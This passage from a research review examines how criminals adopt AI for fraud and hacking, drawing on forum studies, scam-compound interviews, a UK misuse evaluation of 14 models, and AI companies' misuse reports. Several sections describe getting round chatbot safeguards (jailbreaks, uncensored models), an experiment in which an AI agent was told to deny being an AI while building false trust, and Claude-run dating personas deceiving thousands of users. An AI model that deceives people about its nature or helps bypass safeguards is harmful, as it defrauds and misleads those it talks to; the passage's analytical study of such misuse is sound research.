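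When a gang divides its work among departments, speeding up one of them may not let it commit more crimes. Gressel and colleagues mapped a division of about 300 people in Myanmar. About 87% of them made first contact and built trust, while the other 13% handled the final extraction of money, the laundering, the technical systems and the management. Suppose AI makes the first group's work ten times faster. If everyone could do every job, the formula gives 1/(0.13 + 0.087), so the division could run 4.6 times as many frauds. But the closers, who carry out the final extraction, are the most skilled people in the compound, and few chat workers could replace them. If the closers and launderers are already fully busy, the division can't run any more frauds than before. It would just need about 26 chat workers instead of 261, which would save a great deal of money.

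Offenders can also pay someone else to deal with the bottleneck. Crime-as-a-service is the sale or rental of criminal tools and labour to people who could not supply their own. *Plug and Prey?*, a study of what specialists sell on anonymous online markets, describes how such outsourcing lowers the barriers for aspiring criminals. If the fraudster in the table hires a launderer, their own work falls from 80 hours to 14, a speed-up of 5.7, and the launderer works the other 20 hours. If thousands of fraudsters speed up their conversations and all want laundering, its price will probably rise, and launderers may take a good part of the fraudsters' gains from AI.

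However, this arithmetic leaves out people who, like the person who wanted a fake image, couldn't commit the offence without AI. For a fraudster who speaks no English and wants American victims, a translating model makes the crime possible rather than faster.

### How a crime gets started and stops growing

Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, deal with both kinds of gain by treating cybercriminals as entrepreneurs. Their account follows a new type of crime through six stages:

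1. Preconditions make the crime possible.
2. Barriers to entry, such as a skill or a scarce resource, keep most people out.
3. Pathways to scale let those who get in grow.
4. Bottlenecks slow the growth.
5. Defenders are absent or ineffective for a time.
6. Saturation sets a limit.

The investment fraud relies on tools such as dating apps, private messaging and cryptocurrency. AI has made it easier to enter by lowering the language barrier. Gangs expanded by filling buildings with workers, many of them coerced, and AI gives them another way to grow. The bottlenecks are getting victims to send money and laundering it. Fraudsters move victims from dating sites to private messages early on, partly to avoid the platforms' monitoring. AI could also saturate the pool of potential victims sooner, since every gang can send more messages to the same people.

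Who gains from a tool depends partly on whether it lowers a barrier, which brings in newcomers, or relieves a bottleneck, which mostly helps existing criminals. A tool may do one without the other. For example, a model that translates lets a beginner start, but the beginner still has to launder the money and has fewer contacts to help with that.

The framework also gives reasons to expect slow change. Criminals can't raise money from investors, so they have to pay for new ideas out of their profits. A Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the paper compares this to running a technology start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) adds that criminals have no institutions to protect a young business from predatory rivals or the police, and that many experiments fail before they grow. It argues that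 the boring work of administration, customer management and cashing out is a key barrier to scale in many cybercrimes.

That last point weakens the table's assumption that AI does nothing for laundering. Some laundering work is clerical, such as keeping records, tracking transfers, and answering the same questions from mules. Legitimate companies are putting a lot of effort into automating this kind of work, and criminals can use the same products. The part that depends on trusted people would remain, and nobody seems to have measured how large it is.

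### What fraudsters discuss on Dread

If AI can take over some steps of a fraud more easily than others, fraudsters should show more interest in it at those steps. The most direct evidence comes from Dread, a Reddit-like forum on the dark web that opened in 2018. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine of its communities, dated February 2018 to January 2026. To choose the communities, the researchers started with the forum's main fraud community and the 20 others mentioned there most often, then left out those with a much wider scope, those that served particular marketplaces, and those with little activity. They sorted the nine into six stages of fraud and searched for 32 AI-related expressions, from ChatGPT to WormGPT, a model marketed to criminals.

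| Stage | Communities | Posts and comments | Mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical capability | Hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Obtaining data | Stolen cards, card skimmers | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud, refunds | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| False identity | Fake IDs, forgeries | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |
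| Total | | 373,024 | 1,102 | 0.30% |

There were 83 mentions of AI in the 58 months before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 and 1,019 in the 38 months after it, so the monthly rate rose about nineteenfold. Sundriyal and colleagues calculate a twentyfold rise because they count the later period, December 2022 to January 2026, as 35 months. The stages differ more in when the mentions began. People in the hacking community were already mentioning AI in April 2018. The first mention in the banking community came in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the laundering community came in February 2025, 27 months after it.

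In the hacking community, posts about AI drew about as many comments as other posts, but in the communities for stolen cards and skimmers, they drew a median of eight comments, against four for other posts. Sundriyal and colleagues think people respond more to AI where it is still unusual and treat it as routine where it is common. That is plausible, but it rests on 29 posts about AI in the card communities, and a post can also attract comments because readers think it is nonsense.

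Overall, they think AI has spread through the "upstream" communities, where people build tools and share knowledge, but has barely reached the "downstream" ones, where people forge documents, exploit banks and launder money. They doubt the stronger claims that AI has opened up fraud to everyone. They also suggest that investigators could watch the upstream communities for early warning of new methods.

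Mentions of AI are concentrated mostly in the hacking community, where they are about six times as frequent as at any other stage. Among the other five, the frequency of mentions doesn't clearly separate upstream from downstream stages, since the forgers mention AI slightly more often than the general fraud communities and about twice as often as the card thieves. The low counts in banking and laundering are partly due to the size of those communities. If people in the laundering community had mentioned AI as often as the card thieves did, there would have been about 11 mentions instead of five. All five were in comments and could have come from one conversation, so it's hard to tell from them when AI arrived in laundering.

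Members of the hacking community also discuss malicious software, server flaws and networks of hijacked computers, which are useful for many offences besides fraud. Of the 15,025 accounts that posted there, 4,362 (29%) also posted in the fraud or refund communities. Some of the rest may be fraudsters who never posted elsewhere, but many of the 682 mentions probably came from people with other aims. Their interest also fits the rival explanation that skill decides who adopts AI, since people who write code are most likely to find a coding assistant useful.

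Sundriyal and colleagues suspect that posts about false identities and banks are largely advertisements, and that the business itself continues in private messages. They acknowledge that AI may seem absent from the later steps of a crime because of how offenders talk on semi-public forums, because adoption is delayed, or because AI is of limited use there. Secrecy alone does not easily explain its absence from laundering, since members of that community discuss laundering openly but seldom mention AI. Their posts receive a median of four comments, more than posts at any other stage. This gives some support to the idea that AI has little to offer at this step, though Sundriyal and colleagues expect that if AI does become important in actual operations, it will appear in laundering first. Launderers rely heavily on one another for advice, and they might start asking a chatbot instead.

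Even on a frank forum, mentions are a poor measure of use, since someone who translates messages with ChatGPT every day may not think it worth posting about. The six stages also leave out the longest step of the investment fraud, the weeks of conversation with a victim. The execution stage covers discussion of banks' security and fraud checks, but no community is devoted to those conversations. The Dread figures therefore hardly cover the work of the 34 insiders who told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT every day.

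## Why have hackers on open forums taken up AI unevenly?

The Dread figures show that hackers mention AI far more often than launderers do, but Sundriyal and colleagues counted every mention alike, whether it was praise, a question or mockery. Two other studies from 2026 examined what forum members wrote about AI, and both found much interest and much disappointment. Their findings allow a first test of the prediction that hackers who care about status will resist tools that devalue their skill.

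### Two scenarios and a more ordinary reality

Hughes and colleagues began with two extreme scenarios. They call one the Stand-Alone Complex, a phrase from the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*. In this scenario, AI agents become reliable enough for someone to sell a "crime-gang-in-a-box", a package that lets one buyer run a criminal business without a gang. That would change cybercrime as much as crime-as-a-service did. The business would still need some human labour, because police, platforms and rivals would keep disrupting it, and buyers would compete for the same hijacked computers and customers.

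The other scenario, Vibercrime, is named after vibe coding, which means asking an AI for software in plain language and paying little attention to the code it writes. In this scenario, criminals adopt AI piecemeal and their businesses stay much the same. Good programmers get somewhat more done, while beginners flood the market with fragile products they don't understand and can't repair.

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding". They kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025 and read 3,203 of them closely: 300 drawn at random, 300 drawn from across the topics that a statistical model had identified, and 2,603 that a language model had flagged as being about vibe coding or vibe hacking, the use of similar methods to break into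 systems.

The main users of AI in these threads were people running schemes that earn very little per attempt. Some fill websites with text to attract search traffic and collect advertising money. They had automated much of this work long before ChatGPT, since no single page earns enough to be worth writing by hand. From 2024 they complained of falling income, which they blamed on Google's AI summaries and on people asking chatbots instead of searching. They responded by using language models to produce even more pages. Others generated and sold ebooks, often making only a few hundred dollars a week, or ran networks of fake social media accounts.

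Even these schemes took a lot of human work. Members edited AI text to make it sound human, and advised one another to add automated posts to a new account slowly and at irregular intervals so the platform wouldn't ban it. Some people who sold sexual conversations while posing as someone else thought the market was nearly saturated. Customers had become suspicious of anything automated, or had gone to chatbots for company. One member was advised to emphasise that a real woman was answering the messages, and to charge more for it.

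AI also helped members write code, but mostly ordinary code. One member spent an hour trying other people's scripts for downloading emails before ChatGPT wrote one that worked first time. Many of the happiest users were describing their day jobs or hobbies. Members who wanted AI to write a whole project found they had to know enough to notice when the code was wrong and explain what to fix. Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of a member using a language model to find a new security flaw, and almost no discussion of agents that could run the administrative side of a criminal business.

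### What the 97.3% means

Some press coverage of the study made the members' use of AI look much rarer than the researchers had found. The language model that chose threads for close reading had put each of the 97,895 threads under one of five labels:

| Label | Threads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 95,292 | 97.3% |
| Using vibe coding | 1,821 | 1.9% |
| About vibe coding | 432 | 0.4% |
| Changing practice | 244 | 0.2% |
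| Overcoming a barrier | 106 | 0.1% |

CoinGeek's *AI tools used for spam, not cybercrime* reported that the 97.3% were not using AI for crime. But the researchers had told the model to look for vibe coding and vibe hacking, so a thread about mass-producing blog posts with ChatGPT could easily end up under "other". When the researchers read the threads the model had picked out, about 80% were relevant, but the specific label was almost always wrong. The random and topic samples also contained uses of AI that the model had missed entirely and that were far more common than vibe coding. Neither the 97.3% nor the 1.9% measures how many members use AI.

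Euronews' *Cybercriminals gave AI a go and came away disappointed, study finds* (2026) made a different mistake by reporting that the researchers had analysed over 100 million posts, which is the size of the whole archive.

### The change in early 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read 575 threads from the new sample. They found that members began adopting Claude for coding on a large scale in January, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. Members still used it mainly for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and more people now complained about projects that had become impossible to maintain. A typical poster announced finished AI-assisted software and then complained that nobody would pay for it. Members had also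 begun to use agents, mostly for dull maintenance tasks and running bots.

This is much closer to Vibercrime than to the gang in a box. How widely members had adopted coding assistants is less certain, because the language model selected 548 of the 575 threads. Hughes and colleagues warn that such a selection, taken alone, gives a wholly misleading picture of what forum members do, because it picks out threads about vibe coding. Their simple count of threads that mention Claude doesn't have this problem, and it also rose rapidly in early 2026. So the growth is probably real, but the proportion of members who use these tools remains unknown.

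### How an innovation spreads among people who distrust each other

In the other study, Dupont and colleagues treat AI as an innovation that may or may not catch on. They use Everett Rogers's theory, in which people hear about something new, form an opinion of it, decide whether to adopt it, use it, and then confirm or reverse that decision. Rogers thought that an innovation spreads faster if it has the qualities already mentioned (a clear advantage, compatibility with people's values, and low complexity), and if people can try it out first and see the results that others get. As a rough guide, he classed the first 2.5% of adopters as innovators, who tolerate uncertainty, and the next 13.5% as early adopters, whose opinions others respect. An early majority and a late majority follow, with 34% each, and the last 16% are laggards.

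Dupont and colleagues worked with Flare Systems, a security company that collects posts from cybercrime forums. They used its search tool to find discussions of AI and its malicious uses, and got 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. They kept 163 conversations from 21 forums, containing 2,264 messages by 1,661 people. Much of the reduction came from three exclusions. They left out long lists of free AI tools, which didn't assess whether the tools were useful for crime, and schemes for automated cryptocurrency trading, which looked like attempts to swindle other criminals. They also left out discussions of using AI to make pornography or non-consensual intimate images, which came mainly from low-level hacking forums and seemed peripheral to their question.

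The last rule is reasonable in a study of hacking, and Dupont and colleagues acknowledge how harmful such images are. But it excludes offenders who may have had the clearest reason to adopt AI early, since an image generator produces what they want. The study therefore can't show whether people with sexual motives adopted AI faster than those who wanted money.

In the remaining conversations, the most common theme was using legal products such as ChatGPT for crime, at 24.4% of the instances that the researchers coded. The market for purpose-built criminal tools made up 22.8%. Members swapped ideas for rehearsing scam calls with a chatbot, coaching call-centre staff during calls with victims, and having AI agents negotiate with companies whose data a gang had locked. They seemed to see more promise in fraud than in writing malicious software.

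Another 17.6% of the material expressed concerns. Half of this (8.8%) was scepticism about what AI could do, especially about the quality of its code. Members also complained that AI-written posts were making the forums worse (4.8%), and worried that AI companies or the sellers of criminal tools were watching them (3.2%). Only 0.8% rejected AI outright.

Dupont and colleagues concluded that in the first half of 2025 AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity", with a small core of innovators. They propose adding "change retardants" to Rogers's theory, meaning forces that slow an innovation down, such as rumours, fear of betrayal and well-publicised failures. Rogers's own list of qualities that help an innovation spread suggests why criminals are slow to adopt a new tool. Trying one is risky if the seller may be a thief, and people who have done well with one have good reason not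 to show their results.

### Chatbots built for criminals

Forum members most distrusted chatbots built for crime. Sellers began advertising these in 2023 under names such as WormGPT, usually as models without safeguards and sometimes as models trained on hacking material. Hughes and colleagues found that most discussion of them was requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking. Many members who tried the tools said they weren't much use, and there was no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack from them or used them to build anything that worked. The apparent developers of one much-publicised service closed it, complained about the press and said that anyone could get the same answers from ChatGPT with a well-known trick. Interest in such products has declined since early 2024, when members turned to bypassing the safeguards of mainstream models.

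Dupont and colleagues counted 27 criminal AI products in 50 conversations, and 21 of the products came up only once or twice. WormGPT came up most often, in 13 conversations, followed by FraudGPT in nine. ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 conversations about legal tools. Experienced members dismissed several of the criminal products as scams or as renamed, jailbroken versions of ChatGPT, and one warned that a tool for automated phone fraud might send the stolen passwords to its seller.

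The trade in AI tools for hacking continues. CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026) reports that Halcyon, a company that sells protection against ransomware, counted 38 posts about AI tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026 across Telegram channels, dark web forums and underground markets. Halcyon found that WormGPT was still the leading name among models without safeguards. Markovic's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (2026) describes a service called Luciferus that was sold by subscription in September 2026.

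These figures only measure selling, though, and a few sellers reposting their advertisements could account for much of the sudden increase. Halcyon also profits when companies worry about ransomware. But sellers don't usually keep advertising something that nobody buys, so the market may have recovered somewhat since the two forum studies collected most of their data. Even so, *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) reports that criminals mostly trade tools, prompts and access to existing models and rarely build their own.

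### Does pride in skill hold hackers back?

Pride in skill appears to hold hackers back even from AI tools that work well. The best evidence comes from 2026, when the tools had improved. Hughes and colleagues found that AI coding assistants had become normal on forums where members care less about code. On the forums most focused on coding, using them was still controversial because it violated the values of a community built around craft, and many members claimed they could recognise AI-written code from its style.

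If skill alone decided who adopts AI, we would expect skilled programmers to adopt it more readily than others, because Hughes and colleagues also found that people who can already code get the most out of these tools. But one forum member's advice depended on motive. After trying several assistants, this person advised against them because they quickly erode a programmer's skills, but said they might be fine for someone who only wanted to produce scams or phishing.

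Hackers also value learning from each other. Hughes and colleagues found that many newcomers come to the forums for company and belonging as much as for knowledge. Much writing about AI and crime overlooks this when it assumes that a chatbot without safeguards could act as a private tutor for beginners. One member objected to AI-written replies because "Forums are inherently human". Experimenting with criminal chatbots seems to have been part of the fun, a bit like installing the operating system that hackers are expected to use.

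However, the evidence doesn't clearly show that status slows adoption. Members who argue about AI on a coding forum may still use it, and would have good reason to hide it. Some members were already trying to gain status by posting long AI-written explanations of basic security concepts, though other members noticed and made fun of them.

A more serious problem for the prediction is that clever use of AI seems to be earning admiration on some forums, though not on others. Members who defended AI coding argued that only a skilled person could do it well, and one described getting round a chatbot's restrictions as another form of social engineering, the manipulation of people that hackers have long practised. Hughes and colleagues compare this with earlier arguments about renting attacks that knock websites offline. Hackers generally looked down on renting attacks, but they agree much less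 about AI.

Hackers may also resist AI because it threatens their income. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, describes research by the security company Sophos in which forum members feared that AI would take work from people who write malicious software by hand. One of them also predicted that the products would get worse. In the conversations that Dupont and colleagues read, a member who had argued that good malicious software still needs human expertise added that he might be trying to protect his own job. These members seem to take pride in their craft, but they also sell their work and face cheaper competition.

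Elite forums didn't all reject AI either. In March 2025, members of Exploit.in asked for an AI section, and the administrators created one. Status probably affects which uses of AI hackers respect and which they will admit to. It may also slow adoption among hackers who don't care about money, but nobody has compared their actual use of AI with that of hackers who do.

### The old scripts still worked

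A simpler explanation for much of the slow uptake is that most cybercrime already relied on ready-made scripts, website templates and instructions, which forum members sell to each other or give away once they have become less effective. A beginner could run one of these without understanding it, so a lack of programming skill wasn't holding most cybercrime businesses back. Writing a new tool with an AI would take longer, and the beginner would then have to find out why it didn't work. Hughes and colleagues think this is why beginners found little use for coding assistants.

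RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, an August 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, argues more generally that poorly protected victims are so plentiful that most cybercriminals can stick with what works. They innovate only when it raises their profits or restores them after a fall. People who fill websites with text for advertising money fit this pattern, because they turned to AI when their income dropped. They and the buyers of ready-made hacking scripts both want money, so motive can't explain why one group took up AI so much sooner. A better explanation is whether their old methods were still profitable.

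The argument fits the spread of coding assistants in early 2026 less well. Forum members did report falling prices for software work at that time, but the assistants more likely spread because they had become good enough to be worth using. The argument also doesn't explain why people on coding forums would argue about whether using AI is respectable, since they would ignore a tool whose only fault was that it saved no effort.

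### People who don't post

Both studies cover only what people choose to write. CrimeBB's forums are open to anyone, so its data leave out invitation-only groups, the larger gangs, and people who have moved to private chats. Dupont and colleagues had access to some forums that vet their members, including Exploit.in, but people there may also keep their best methods to themselves. Some contributors were probably security analysts pretending to be criminals.

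Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had brought real gains, guides and tools would have appeared on the forums, as they have for earlier innovations, because anyone with a method that worked could sell it or win admiration for it. This is a good argument about tools for beginners, who are the natural customers, but a weaker one about methods that stop working once many people know them. Members may also stop discussing a method because they have succeeded with it. In the same data, discussion of automated article writing peaked early and then declined steadily, which Hughes and colleagues think may be because members had worked out how to do it and no longer needed to ask.

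Hughes and colleagues found no market for AI agents in their data up to the end of 2025, but signs of one have begun to appear. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that the security company Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums, and that talk of AI agents had risen by 67%.

The best way around offenders' silence on forums is to look at what they type when they aren't addressing each other. Coding assistants keep logs of a user's requests on the user's own computer, and Cisco's security researchers collected many such logs from malicious actors' machines. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes people using AI to write malicious software, expand criminal campaigns and search for security flaws. Hughes and colleagues had found no credible account of that last use on the forums up to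 the end of 2025. In Cisco's logs, beginners produced tools that worked but were limited and hard to improve, while experts built sophisticated ones.

The logs come only from people who used AI and were careless enough to leave records, so they can't show how many offenders use it. Heavy use also doesn't guarantee better attacks. In *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026), Selena Larson of the security company Proofpoint says attackers are making many mistakes because they rely on AI, and she sees little sign that they have become more sophisticated. But both the logs and the forums suggest that a hacker's existing skill largely determines how much they get out of AI. The logs could also help test whether motive matters among people of similar skill, since someone who asks for code often reveals what it is for.

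## How much have fraudsters gained?

Hackers who take pride in their code have a reason to refuse AI even when it works. Most fraudsters have no such reason, since a victim's money is worth the same whether a person or AI wrote the messages. If fraudsters gain the most from automation, those who use AI should reach more victims, or take more money per hour of work, than similar fraudsters without it. Almost nobody has directly measured whether they do. The evidence covers what information fraudsters can get from chatbots, how well chatbots hold a conversation, who uses them, and how many victims mention AI.

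### Why a scammer might write a bad email

Some scam emails tell such far-fetched stories about West African fortunes that most people laugh at them. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argued that the absurdity helps the sender. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but somebody has to carry on a long conversation with each person who replies. Someone who chats for a week and then gets suspicious wastes much of the scammer's time. A ridiculous story puts such people off at the start, so those who do reply are unusually gullible.

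In Herley's model, a viable target brings the scammer a net gain of G, and any other target costs C in wasted effort. If a share d of some group is viable, attacking the whole group pays only when

d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable, for example, a success has to be worth more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

AI changes C. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scammer can send a million people either a crude email or a plausible one. Each victim pays $2,000. A conversation costs $50 if a human conducts it and $1 if an AI does.

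| Email | Replies | People who pay | Income | Profit with human chat | Profit with AI chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 100 | 10 | $20,000 | $15,000 | $19,900 |
| Plausible | 2,000 | 30 | $60,000 | −$40,000 | $58,000 |

With human labour, a group of repliers is worth talking to only if more than one in 40 will pay. One in ten people who answer the crude email will pay, compared with about one in 95 of the 1,900 extra people who answer only the plausible one. With AI, the threshold falls to one in 2,000, so the extra people become worth talking to. Even if the AI persuaded only half as many people to pay as a human would, the plausible email would still earn $28,000, nearly twice what the human makes from the crude one.

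So cheap conversation should lead fraudsters to write more believable messages and to keep talking to people they would once have dropped. Scams would then be harder to recognise for anyone who relies on clumsy writing to spot them. The AI in this example also wastes the time of 1,970 people who never pay, compared with 90 for the human.

Herley also described a problem for scammers whose victims are rare. They can profit only by picking targets accurately, but they learn to do that only by finding many victims. AI might solve this problem by making it affordable for scammers to talk to thousands of people and record which ones pay.

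AI saves the scammer money only until a human has to take over. If the AI passed all 2,000 repliers to a human closer at $50 per person, the scammer would lose money again, so the AI has to sort repliers as well as chat with them.

### What a chatbot will tell a would-be fraudster

Herley's argument is about the cost of labour, but AI might also teach fraud to people who don't know how to commit it. Researchers at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested this in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. They asked 14 language models about three crimes: a romance scam, the impersonation of a chief executive to trick an employee into sending money, and identity theft. They wrote separate questions for three kinds of adversary: a lone person with few technical skills, a lone person with programming or security knowledge, and an organised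 group.

Each test was a fixed series of 12 questions, with one version stating a criminal purpose and another an innocent one, such as preparing a presentation on security. Police and policy specialists checked the scenarios, and a language model graded the 20,088 answers on a scale from one to six.

The models gave little help. For usability, 88.5% of answers scored one or two, meaning a refusal or generic information, and only 5.6% contained material that was ready to use. That share was 22.5% for two "uncensored" models, which are open-weight models retrained to remove their safeguards. The most helpful model was one of these, a small version of Meta's Llama, so safeguards mattered more than ability in this test. Some of the original training remained, though. When asked for backstories for fake dating profiles, one uncensored model supplied them but advised the user "to be authentic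 and honest".

The type of adversary made very little difference. On the researchers' statistical scale, the gap between adversaries was 0.35, compared with 2.86 between criminal and innocent wording and 4.82 between the most and least helpful models. The models responded to the request more than to the kind of person making it. This leaves open the rival explanation, that skill decides who gains from AI, because the researchers wrote all the questions in advance. The "skilled" adversary could not ask better follow-up questions based on the answers, so the result does not show what a skilled fraudster could get out of the models.

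The tests also covered only text and simple ways around the safeguards, and the newest models tested were from 2025. A more basic limitation for fraud is that the gangs already know how to cheat people and have playbooks that explain it. The help that workers in scam compounds use every day includes tasks that reveal nothing about how to commit crimes, such as translating "Did you sleep well?" into Portuguese.

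### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues tested AI at slowly winning a stranger's trust. They told 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days as part of a study of online relationships. One of the two was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Its software broke long messages into short bursts, added typing errors and delays, and kept it offline at night. The researchers also instructed it to deny being an AI. Both partners followed a plan based on scam playbooks, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

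About ten volunteers (46%) installed the app for the AI, compared with about four (18%) for the human. Volunteers also trusted the AI more on standard questionnaires (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One called the companionship "almost addictive". Some wondered whether their partner was an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its excuses.

The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle game, which could account for some of the gap. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular jobs, whereas a compound worker may have months of practice and fear a beating for missing a quota. Unlike strangers on a dating site, the volunteers had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each conversation, and nobody asked them for money. The trial is good evidence that an AI can keep up a false friendship for a week, but much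 weaker evidence that it does so better than a professional scammer. Both models are now old, though, and current ones would probably do better.

When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but it might also mean that people notice the clues once they expect a machine. In that case, the AI's advantage would shrink as the public learned that scammers use it.

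### Whose motive runs a scam compound?

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the chat workers follow scripts, work to quotas and pass each victim to a senior specialist before the request for money. The compounds charge the workers for food and lodging to keep them in debt, and one insider described a fee for "breathing seaside air".

ChatGPT fitted into this system without changing it much. Managers, fearing surveillance by the Chinese government, told workers to avoid Chinese models. Some gangs employed AI specialists, but fewer than 35% of interviewees described trials in which one worker used AI to chat with several victims at once.

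Most of the people who type scam messages don't get the money. Many are trafficking victims who want to meet their quota and avoid punishment. The managers' motive is the one that matters for adoption, since they choose the tools and keep the proceeds. Their choices do look instrumental, because they stuck with trafficked labour when it cost less than access to a model. A desire for money therefore leads them to the cheapest option, which may be coerced labour rather than AI.

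Some scam gangs were still recruiting workers in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based around the Cambodian town of Poipet, that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at once. Its members used ChatGPT to write as invented people, forge documents, advertise "chatter" jobs with flights and meals included, and keep records of workers' debts and fines. By its members' own account, the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, a modest number for an operation using AI.

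This matches OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), which reported a year earlier that every scam operation the company had banned that year used AI mainly to do familiar things faster and on a larger scale. One gang invited people to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen investors seemed to be discussing their profits. The gang had written the whole discussion in Chinese and translated it as a single block, so one worker could play all the investors.

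### Three AI personas to one human

One fraud was much more automated. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic describes a China-based app studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. The apps advertised their service as fully human.

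Users in the United States swiped through profiles. About three-quarters were AI personas, and the rest were real people whom the studio paid by the task. These gig workers made live video calls and followed users on social media, which Claude couldn't do, and this helped convince users that the app was genuine. Even the workers' chat was partly automated, since a smaller model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one.

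The AI personas produced about 170,000 messages a day. A person typing one message every 30 seconds for 12 hours would write 1,440, so the studio would have needed about 120 people to match that by hand. That is a big saving in labour, but fraudsters could already work at this scale before AI. The division in Myanmar that Gressel and colleagues mapped had more than twice as many people doing this kind of work.

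The way the apps made money probably explains why the studio could automate so much. Each message used up part of a quota, and users paid for more, so the conversation itself brought in small sums. Nobody had to persuade a victim to hand over their savings, the step that the compounds won't automate. The studio still faced other obstacles, such as app review, and it built screens that appeared only during the review to get past Apple's and Google's reviewers.

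The case is strong evidence of the studio's reach, but Anthropic doesn't report what the studio earned or how many people it reached before it had AI. Anthropic also picked the case because it was unusual.

A fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia automated less. Its operators typed requests into ChatGPT by hand and also used an automated chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* reports that victims had to complete "missions" that required larger and larger payments. The operators' messages mentioned hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not confirm the income.

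### What victims lost

If AI had greatly increased fraudsters' takings, the increase should show up in complaints. The FBI linked $893 million in reported losses to AI in 2025, about 4% of all internet crime losses reported to it. The total was $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Even if no losses had been linked to AI in 2024, AI-linked losses would account for only about a fifth of the increase.

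In figures from IC3, the FBI's complaint center, AI was linked to about 7% of investment fraud losses ($632 million of $8.6 billion), compared with about 2% of losses in all other categories. This fits the idea that AI is most useful in frauds that need a lot of conversation, but it may only mean that victims who lose their savings look harder at how it happened.

AI-linked complaints involved an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment fraud raises the AI-linked average. The average loss was $145,000 in complaints of AI-linked investment fraud and about $14,500 in other AI-linked complaints, so the higher overall figure doesn't show that AI makes a fraud more profitable.

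Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) quotes the FBI saying that cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost victims $7.2 billion, are "largely perpetrated by organized criminal enterprises based in Southeast Asia". If workers across these enterprises' compounds use ChatGPT as routinely as the people Gressel and colleagues interviewed, AI probably had some part in most of that $7.2 billion, far more than the share where victims noticed it. But that would include scams where AI only translated a few messages, and the gangs stole billions before they had ChatGPT.

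### Before and after ChatGPT

Luu and Samuel approached the question through timing. They counted weekly reports of malicious internet addresses on AbuseIPDB, a site that system administrators use to warn one another, from January 2022 to October 2023. They also counted reports of cryptocurrency scams on a site called Chainabuse from January 2021 to October 2023. For each series they estimated

Y = β0 + β1·(time) + β2·(after release) + β3·(time since release)

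Y is the number of reports in a week, β1 is the existing trend, β2 is any sudden jump after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and β3 is any change in the trend after that.

| | Malicious addresses per week | Cryptocurrency scams per week |
|---|---|---|
| Trend before release (β1) | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Jump at release (β2) | +1,120,000 | +722 |
| Change in trend afterwards (β3) | −16,670 | +10.2 |

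Reports of malicious addresses jumped by roughly a quarter of their level just before release, and reports of scams by roughly three-quarters. Both jumps are statistically significant, and the jump in scam reports persisted when Luu and Samuel controlled for the price of Bitcoin. Scam reports then grew faster than before, while reports of malicious addresses levelled off, although the levelling off could easily be chance (p = 0.079).

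The method can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of anything else that happened at about the same time. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release, which could have affected both the number of scams and people's readiness to report them. Luu and Samuel had no comparison series, such as a type of crime that a chatbot couldn't help with, to rule out such causes. Their data also count reports, so the numbers can rise without any more crime if a reporting site gains users or security software starts reporting automatically.

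The jump also came too soon. The compound insiders described language models becoming their central writing tool in 2024, more than a year after the release. It's hard to believe that criminals had automated enough by December 2022 to add more than a million malicious addresses a week. Something probably changed around then, but the study gives little reason to think it was fraudsters automating their conversations with AI.

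### Are people getting harder to fool?

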